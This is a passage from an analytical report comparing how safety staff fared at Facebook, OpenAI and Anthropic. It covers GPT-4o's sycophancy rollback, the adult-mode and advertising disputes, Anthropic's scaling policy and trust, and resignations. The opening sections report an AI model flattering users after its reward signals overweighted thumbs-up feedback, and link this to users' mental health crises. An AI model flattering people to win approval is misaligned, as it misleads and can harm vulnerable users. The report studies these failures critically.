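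OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, gives an unusually frank account of what went wrong. During training, a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to produce high-scoring responses. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

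For example, the main signal might give an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while user feedback gives them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores 7.4 and the flattering one 5.8. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery although nobody chose that as a goal.

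OpenAI then checked the updated model in four ways:

- It ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of personality.
- Experienced model designers talked to the model at length, in what the company called "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations looked mainly for ways a malicious user could do harm, and a bad result could block the launch.
- A small number of ordinary users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

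None of these checks was designed to catch sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and OpenAI's published guidelines told the model to avoid it. The automated tests looked good and users in the A/B test liked the model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of those impressions alone. It chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

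### What the New York Times added

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions, and the one that did best with users was called HH internally. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure for the product team.

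A team called Model Behavior, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the vibe check. A member said the team had found that HH did too much to keep a conversation going and gave too much praise. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI gave a different account, saying that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts may be true if the Slack discussion was separate from the formal test results. The difference matters because launching despite a vague feeling is easier to excuse than launching despite a problem the company's own specialists had named.

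In both versions, someone with authority over the product went ahead despite the testers' objection, so the testers were overruled as this report defines the term. Neither account names that person or says the testers demanded that the launch stop.

### Withdrawal and new rules

Users began complaining at once, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which reduced the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

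This was fast compared with Facebook, which had taken years to stop rewarding angry reactions. It helped that the fault was obvious. Anyone could post a screenshot of ChatGPT praising a terrible idea, but Facebook users couldn't see how many points an angry reaction was worth.

The repair was also incomplete. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, although Sam Altman had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic and GG was one of them. The company did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding by going back further. GG remained the default, and GPT-5, a less validating model, did not replace GPT-4o until August.

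Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI withdrew HH after only a few days, so it can't account for most of the cases, and some of these people might have become ill anyway. But the cases suggest that the milder flattery OpenAI kept was a more serious problem than HH's absurd flattery.

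OpenAI also changed its review rules, promising to treat deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

The first of these rules is a real gain for OpenAI's testers if the company keeps to it, because their judgement can now stop a launch without quantitative evidence. Facebook's integrity teams never had any comparable power. The rule covers the kind of faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026.

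### Why a user test can miss serious harm

OpenAI blamed its A/B tests for lacking the right signals. The number of users is another difficulty. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's safety staff analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users. That would be 560,000 of 800 million users.

Suppose a new version raises this rate by half, and 10,000 people try it in an A/B test. About 7 of them would have shown such signs with the old version, and 10 or 11 would with the new one. Even if someone were counting, a difference of three or four people could easily be due to chance. But the same increase across all 800 million users would affect 280,000 more people. The test would clearly show whether users preferred the new version, because all 10,000 would provide evidence about that.

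The Facebook growth team's assessment of group invitations had the same weakness. Safety staff who rely on their own judgement in such a case aren't necessarily less scientific than the people with the test results.

### The return to usage targets

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues had objected when OpenAI began tracking usage closely in early 2023. OpenAI was still mainly a research organisation, and these colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used its products. The company now describes its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokesperson said OpenAI looks at whether people return because this shows ChatGPT is useful.

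That is a fair reason to track the number, since people do tend to abandon useless software. The trouble is that they also come back to a chatbot that they depend on emotionally. In a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, OpenAI's researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. They had expected the more humanlike voice mode to matter, but it made no difference. The people with the worst mental and social outcomes were those who used ChatGPT the most. (Lonely people may simply use it more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm.)

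GPT-5 pushed back more against delusional thinking, and outside psychiatrists judged it safer than GPT-4o. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

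Facebook's MSI score gave staff a similar problem, but it rewarded each extra comment and reshare. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question about a recipe adds as much to a count of daily users as someone who talks to it for nine hours, so OpenAI could meet its target entirely by attracting more people who ask brief questions. It could also meet the target by making the chatbot warmer, and Turley's complaint that users weren't connecting with the safer version suggests that the company was at least tempted to do this.

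### Adult mode

In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, an app called Replika used OpenAI's technology to offer artificial friends, and many users fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the underlying model with questions about suicide and eating disorders and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Some staff thought working with Replika was too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content.

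In October 2025, Altman reversed course and announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. He described this as treating "adult users like adults" and told critics that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). He had not told his own staff beforehand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

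Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed "Adult Mode". Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed 'Adult Mode' for alleged discrimination* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says she was concerned about its effect on users' well-being and the safety of children.

OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, after she had taken a leave of absence. The stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She denied discriminating against anyone, Landymore reported in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she had raised, according to TechSpot.

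The public evidence doesn't establish that her opposition contributed to her dismissal. She objected to adult mode and later lost her job, but that sequence is consistent with both the company's explanation and a less innocent one. To judge between them, outsiders would need to see the complaint against her and know how OpenAI had handled similar complaints about other executives. The reason for her dismissal doesn't affect whether her objection was sound.

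In the same week that Altman announced adult mode for ChatGPT, OpenAI introduced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. The council's role was to advise the company and ask questions, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* relays the Journal's finding that all eight members warned against the plan. They thought users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to use adult mode. One member feared a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI kept working on the feature after these warnings.

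The council was right to worry about minors. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour, but at one point its software mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults. The Decoder put ChatGPT's weekly users under 18 at about 100 million, so about 12 million of them could have passed as adults. Most would presumably never have asked for erotica, but if 5 per cent had, that would be 600,000 children.

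OpenAI first planned to launch adult content in ChatGPT in December 2025, then in early 2026. In late March it shelved the feature indefinitely, saying it wanted to do long-term research on sexual conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives details from the Financial Times. Engineers struggled to make models trained to avoid sexual content produce it reliably, and training on sexual material led to outputs describing illegal acts. Some employees doubted that the project fitted OpenAI's mission, and some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for something with a "relatively small upside". The project still had no launch date that September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

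The opponents got what they wanted, at least for now, although Beiermeister was already gone. It is hard to say how much the staff contributed, because by March almost every other consideration favored the same decision. OpenAI was facing lawsuits from bereaved families and dropping side projects such as its video app, Sora. The same objections might have achieved less if erotica had looked likely to become a big business. Still, OpenAI stopped before launch, whereas Meta released chatbots that could engage in sexual role-play despite similar warnings.

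### Hitzig's comparison with Facebook

OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, and Zoë Hitzig resigned that week. She had been a researcher at the company for two years, working on how it built and priced its models and on early safety policies. She explained her decision in a New York Times essay reprinted by DT Next.

Hitzig objected to building an advertising business on what people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs. They had shared these things partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and nobody yet had the tools to understand how such material could be used to manipulate them. She did not object to advertising as such, because AI is expensive to run and adverts can fund access for people who couldn't otherwise afford it.

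Hitzig's comparison with Facebook concerned the company's broken promises. In its early years, Facebook told users they would control their data and vote on policy changes. It later abolished the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes Facebook had presented as giving users more control had made private information public. Hitzig attributed the gradual erosion of its promises to an advertising model that rewarded engagement. She expected OpenAI's first adverts to follow its principles but thought later ones might not, because the company was building an economic engine that "creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

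She proposed three alternatives. Businesses that use AI to replace expensive labour could pay a surcharge to fund free access, much as American telephone companies pay into a fund for rural service. OpenAI could keep the adverts but give an independent board, including representatives of users, binding power over which conversations advertisers' systems may use. Alternatively, a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act for the users could control the data.

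Hitzig wrote that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer, but she did not mention a specific proposal that the company refused. Her argument depends mainly on incentives. Unlike most resignation statements, hers includes a prediction that outsiders can check.

### How the advertising has developed

OpenAI had published its advertising principles three weeks before the essay, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) by Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business. OpenAI made five commitments. Advertising would support the company's mission. It would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Advertisers would not see conversations or buy users' data. Users could turn off personalisation and would always have a way to avoid adverts. OpenAI would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and would put trust ahead of revenue.

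The post also described narrower limits for the first test. The table compares these limits and one promise from the launch announcement with what OpenAI did later.

| | Early 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Below the answer | Also during image generation, from October |
| How the system picks an advert | By the current conversation | Also by past chats, from the February launch |
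| Sensitive subjects | No adverts near health, mental health or politics | Some health and finance adverts allowed by August |
| Targeting | "Guardrails" against narrow targeting | Custom audiences and targeting by location by August |
| Availability | United States | 89 countries by October |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), already included the use of past chats, which users can switch off. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that in the European Union, the company needs consent to use earlier conversations, but not to choose a generic advert based on the current one. The rules described in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) do not necessarily reverse the January limit, because a health company can be allowed to advertise without its adverts being placed beside conversations about someone's illness. Southern did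 find, however, that the rules had changed four times since March.

Custom audiences are lists of specific people, such as past customers, whom an advertiser wants to reach. They may conflict with a promise to prevent narrow targeting, depending on how small a list OpenAI accepts.

By the end of August, the adverts were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company repeated its commitments on labelling, privacy and independent answers, and said its measures of trust had stayed strong. By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

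Hitzig's prediction has so far come true only in part. OpenAI has loosened several limits that it had described as temporary, but there is no public evidence that it has broken any of the five main commitments. Outside researchers have started to examine the system. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who sees the adverts. It is harder for outsiders to check whether advertising affects the answers, because they would have to know how ChatGPT would have replied without it.

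Eight months is also too short a test, since Facebook's promises eroded over years and OpenAI's incentive to go further is probably still growing. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so $1 billion a year from adverts is less than a dollar per user, whereas a subscriber to the cheapest paid plan in the United States brings in $96 a year. Most of the obvious ways to narrow that gap involve showing more adverts or knowing more about the people who see them.

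OpenAI's commitment not to optimise for time spent also leaves it free to set a target for daily users, as it did in October 2025. Hitzig thought the company was probably already pursuing that kind of target by making its models more flattering. The GPT-4o episode partly supports her, since the version that brought people back more often was also the more flattering one. But OpenAI withdrew it within days, and the documented cause was too much weight on user feedback rather than a plan to make people dependent.

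### Tom Cunningham's second departure

Tom Cunningham, the data scientist whose memo described the public policy team's vetoes at Facebook, left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. In December, Wired reported that he had told colleagues in a parting message about a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. Unnamed sources told the magazine that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, such as lost jobs.

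Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in a memo to staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI was releasing AI into the world as well as studying it, it also had to take responsibility for outcomes and build solutions. A spokesperson said OpenAI had hired its first chief economist and widened its economic research.

Kwon's position is sensible but incomplete. A company that finds its product is putting people out of work ought to do more than publish a paper about it. But outsiders can't judge the proposed solution unless they know what the problem is, and the company's own economists may be the only people with the data to describe it. Meta's executives faced much the same choice after the Haugen leak.

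Cunningham has now left two companies with similar complaints that concern for the company's interests was distorting work that should have been neutral. Both companies may have done this, or he may be quicker than most people to object to it. Other documents support his account of Facebook fairly well, which is some reason to take his complaint about OpenAI seriously. However, the public account of his OpenAI message is much less detailed and doesn't identify a particular suppressed study.

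### Former Facebook staff at OpenAI

At least four people with significant jobs at OpenAI had worked at Facebook. Cunningham was one. Another, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, led Facebook's Responsible AI team and later OpenAI's Preparedness team. Simo ran the Facebook app from 2019 to 2021, a period that includes the disputes over the 2020 election. David Dugan, a former Meta advertising executive, took over OpenAI's advertising sales in March 2026, according to PPC Land.

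In the most important case, the dates suggest that these people did not bring Facebook's habits to OpenAI. OpenAI began tracking daily and weekly use in early 2023 and released the flattering update in April 2025, months before Simo started work there. Turley, who wanted the usage figures, had come from Dropbox and Instacart.

Advertising fits the theory better, since Simo announced it and Dugan sells it. But a company that has decided to sell adverts will naturally hire people who know how, and many of those people have worked at Meta, so the hiring could as easily be a result of the decision as a cause. Former Facebook employees also disagree. Cunningham left both companies unhappy with how they treated inconvenient research, and Quiñonero Candela spent years on teams meant to limit harm.

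The overlap makes it hard for OpenAI to plead ignorance. Simo had managed a product whose staff warned repeatedly about optimising for engagement, so OpenAI had at least one senior executive in a position to know how such warnings can fail. She may not have drawn the same lessons from Facebook as Hitzig did, but her five principles could be read as evidence that she drew some of them.

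## Anthropic, a company founded by safety researchers

The executives of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started the company because they were worried about AI, whereas Facebook's integrity staff had to persuade executives who cared mostly about other things. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, though personal conflicts with Sam Altman may also have contributed. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and the company had a safety team before it had a product.

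Dario Amodei, the chief executive, justifies the company with something like the inside-influence theory, applied to a whole firm. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a careful company among the leaders could lower the risk from everyone's AI. Rivals would copy its published safety methods and compete with it for staff who wanted a responsible employer. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He calls this strategy the "Race to the Top", and admits that it works best for the company in the lead, which also speeds up the whole field.

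### Who decides under the scaling policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Internal experts assess the models and draft the report, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release.

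The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to protect the company's mission, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies would create much of the risk anyway.

On paper, the scaling officer has far more power than Samidh Chakrabarti had at Facebook. The officer approves relevant decisions about models, reviews major contracts and makes sure the safety work has enough resources. But the officer also proposes changes to the policy and interprets it, and the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. The two people known to have held the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, are both co-founders. A co-founder may find it easier than an ordinary employee to refuse the chief executive, but is more likely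 to share his assumptions.

Anthropic staff can report possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose who receives the report, and at least one option is an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public.

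This channel is useful to someone who sees a colleague skip a required test, but much less so to someone who thinks the policy is too weak, because that person has no breach to report.

### The trust and the founders

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, but ordinary shareholders have little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the seven founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, which lets them choose the other three of the seven directors.

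Safety staff at Anthropic, like those at OpenAI, therefore work under an authority that ranks above the chief executive. Observers disagree about how much power the trust has. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that it can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) reports the view of Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, that the trustees have no authority over daily decisions. A former employee doubted that the trust had "any meaningful power". Apart from the Risk Reports it has to approve, the trust's main power is to replace directors, which is a slow and drastic way to settle a dispute about one model.

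The trust was not using all of its power in the weeks before the listing. One of its four board seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive broke ties under the rules at the time.

The board also has a check on the trust. A board committee can reject the trust's choice for one of its four board seats and put the matter to a vote of employees. That seat and the founders' three would make a majority of the seven-member board. This is probably what Mowshowitz (2026) meant when he wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision in 2023, whereas Anthropic's staff have a formal vote, though only on this one seat.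 The vote could help or harm safety, depending on what staff want by then, and many of them own shares.

Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, regards the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its members in October were Neil Shah, a global health expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Stubbs was appointed that month, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. None of the four is best known for work on AI safety, so they presumably depend on staff to tell them when a technical argument is wrong.

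### How the commitments loosened

In its first scaling policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless such safeguards were in place.

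Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The table lists some of the main changes since 2025, most of them from the company's own changelog.

| Version | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security for the riskiest models no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so the risk hardly changed |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the promise to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever rivals did | A careful company that paused alone might leave careless ones to set the pace |
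| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust can demand outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers | None in the changelog |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fully unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, not all staff with regular clearance | Some details are too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

The first change came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected to that standard. The reason may have been sound, but a security standard does little to constrain a company that can narrow it just before having to meet it. The July change means that the full report might reach only 4 per cent of a workforce of 5,000. Under the previous version, many more employees could have noticed that something was missing.

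The February change matters most. Anthropic argued that the public cares about the total risk from all developers. It said that if one company pauses to build safeguards while the others continue, the least careful companies take the lead, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

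Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead over every competitor, and the promise lasts only as long as the lead. In the second, all the competitors with such models can make a strong case that they are safe, and Anthropic has to match them. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with a careless rival, although safeguards would probably be under the most pressure then. This situation is realistic, since Amodei wrote that American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

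There is a decent case for the rewrite, since a promise gives staff false confidence if executives would break it under pressure, and the new version added the Risk Reports and more outside review. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the two promises do not cover, but a safety researcher would find it much harder to hold the company to that than to a commitment that it will pause.

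### A threshold reached in November

One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic treats it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of progress has doubled and AI is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if models would normally gain the equivalent of a ninefold increase in scale each year, they would instead gain the equivalent of an 81-fold increase.

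The July revision also settled an argument about this threshold. Anthropic does not count the threshold as met if progress is steady, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company was looking for the start of runaway acceleration, and it reasoned that a steady trend might simply continue.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, and notes that both claims can be true.

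Under the original policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it reached a threshold without the required safeguards. A model that crosses this threshold now requires an outside review if the public Risk Report leaves out important information, and a delay is required only in the two situations described above. It is unclear whether the review applies yet, because the policy ties it to individual models and Anthropic's finding was about its overall progress.

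### Delays

Anthropic has sometimes held back anyway. It had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and, by its own account, kept it private to do more safety testing and avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began before Anthropic had released Claude.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first main stage of building it, by at least six weeks. According to Lotz, Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models,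 which may be a separate measure.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. OpenAI's Superalignment team had the opposite experience when it asked for computing power.

The delay could be expensive. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10 per cent, releasing it six weeks late would cost nearly $800 million. Facebook's executives refused proposals that were measured to reduce engagement only slightly. But Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement.

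### Two people who left and one who stayed

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and published his farewell letter. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, not just AI. He said he had repeatedly seen, in himself and within the company, how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions, and that staff faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He was also proud of his work there, including deploying defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and planned to spend time on poetry.

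His letter is better evidence of pressure than of anyone being overruled, because he named no specific decision. He also did not mention Anthropic's scaling policy, so the letter does not establish a connection to the rewritten version the company published about two weeks later.

Jacob Coxon was much more specific about what he feared when he resigned in September 2026, warning that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (PBS, 2026) reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and thought the two companies were too focused on beating each other. He gave up money to say this, telling Axios that he left two months before he would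 have received any of his shares (*Scoop*, 2026).

Coxon worked on pretraining and was not safety staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He objected to the company's whole direction, and no safeguard an integrity team might propose would have satisfied him.

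The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that they were not clearly on track for one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* takes this to mean that the company is not on a path to finding a plan, which is slightly stronger than what he wrote.

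Hubinger and Coxon seem to disagree mainly about what a worried person should do. Hubinger could write this under his own name and keep his job. At Facebook, Guy Rosen reproached Chakrabarti for much milder internal criticism. Anthropic tolerates far more open dissent than Facebook did, but an executive can welcome a researcher's warning and still train the next model on schedule.

### Shared beliefs and competition

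Because Anthropic's founders fear AI, one might expect them to have removed the conflict that led Facebook to reject so many proposals. The delay, the staff transfers and Hubinger's frankness support that expectation. So does the founders' ability, like Mark Zuckerberg's, to accept slower growth without fear that ordinary shareholders will remove them.

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it could not promise certain safeguards because its rivals might not adopt them. In April 2020 Zuckerberg required that a remedy not materially reduce meaningful social interactions, Facebook's measure of engagement. Anthropic's first promise to delay has a similar condition, based on its lead over competitors instead of engagement.

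The new condition is harder for staff to argue with because it is also about safety. Suppose a two-month delay would cut the chance that Anthropic's model causes a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, but would let a less careful rival take the lead. The delay makes the world more dangerous if the risk from the rival's model rises from 2 per cent to 2.3 per cent as a result, but safer if it rises only to 2.1 per cent. Nobody can measure how much the delay raises the rival's risk, so a sincere executive can reject almost any safeguard that slows the company down on safety grounds. Facebook's staff could at least test how a change affected engagement.

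Amodei's proposals show the effect of competition. He wants a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try 14 days on its own. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the share prospectus, the company will slow down further only if the whole industry does, and it believes it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Prospectuses list every risk to investors, so that last point may sound more like a plan than the company intended.

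Competition does not excuse everything, because Anthropic chose to compete at the front. Amodei concedes that his "race to the top" still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz (2026) uses this against him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that if Anthropic could raise standards from second place, it need not push its rivals to build superintelligence faster. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". A spokesperson answered that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

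The evidence suggests that competition creates the conflict even when founders care about safety, though the founders' beliefs do seem to have changed some outcomes. It is hard to imagine Facebook in 2020 moving more than 100 people from growth to integrity without a scandal. But those beliefs could also make the founders more willing to overrule staff. An executive who thinks humanity's safety depends on his company staying ahead has a stronger reason to refuse a delay than one who only wants a bonus.

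### The missing internal record

No collection of internal Anthropic documents comparable to Haugen's is known to be public. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew, but no public document records a specific refusal the way Anna Stepanov's memo did at Facebook. The trust's governing agreement was also not public when loops described the company's structure in October 2026.

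The evidence about Anthropic is probably biased in the opposite direction from the evidence about Facebook, because a company's announcements mostly cover the disputes that safety staff won. Anthropic announced that it had delayed a model by six weeks, but outsiders do not know whether its safety staff had asked for six weeks or six months.

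## Taking a concern outside the company

Employees who cannot persuade their managers can go to a regulator, a legislator or a reporter, and at some AI companies they can now talk to an outside evaluator. Frances Haugen used the first three routes, and most of her legal protection came from laws written to protect investors. Some newer laws are meant to protect AI staff, but each covers only certain people or dangers.

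### How Haugen got the documents out

Haugen first contacted Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal on the day Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity. In the conversation that Hendrix published, she recalled that Horwitz had approached her earlier and that she read his past work before answering. His coverage of Facebook in India persuaded her that he cared about people in fragile countries.

Haugen stayed at Facebook for about five more months. By then she was working on counter-espionage alongside former FBI agents, and whenever she messaged Horwitz she wondered who else was reading. She nearly gave up several times. Horwitz helped her think through the risks, but he could not ask her to take a particular document or promise that she would be all right.

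Haugen had moved to Puerto Rico, and she then found that Facebook did not let staff live in a US territory. She chose to leave the company, which gave her about three weeks to collect documents. Horwitz flew out and asked questions while she searched for papers far outside her own job. Facebook's systems recorded what employees opened, so she expected every morning to be caught, but nobody stopped her.

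Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit legal organisation, helped Haugen plan the release and seek protection as a federal whistleblower, according to *Frances Haugen*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. She had hoped to stay anonymous, but her lawyers called that "delusional" because Facebook could check who had opened the documents as soon as reporters asked it for comment. In August 2021 she decided to go public so that Facebook would not be the one to introduce her to the public. The Wall Street Journal's stories began in September, she appeared on television on 3 October, and she testified to the Senate two days later. Almost 20 other news outlets then published stories based on the same documents.

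### Why the complaints were about investors

Haugen's lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC can't order a company to make its product safer, and in 2021 no other federal agency had clear authority over how a social media feed ranked posts. But a listed company breaks the law if it makes false statements that matter to investors. The complaints therefore compared what Facebook had told the public with what its researchers had written.

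For example, Facebook's published figure for catching hate speech was much higher than its internal estimate. The SEC would have had to decide whether the difference misled investors, which is hard to show when both figures could be accurate.

This framing gave Haugen several protections. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rewards of 10 to 30 per cent of the money the SEC collects in large cases. An SEC rule also bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the commission. That rule was probably the most useful to Haugen, since she had already resigned and Facebook could no longer fire her.

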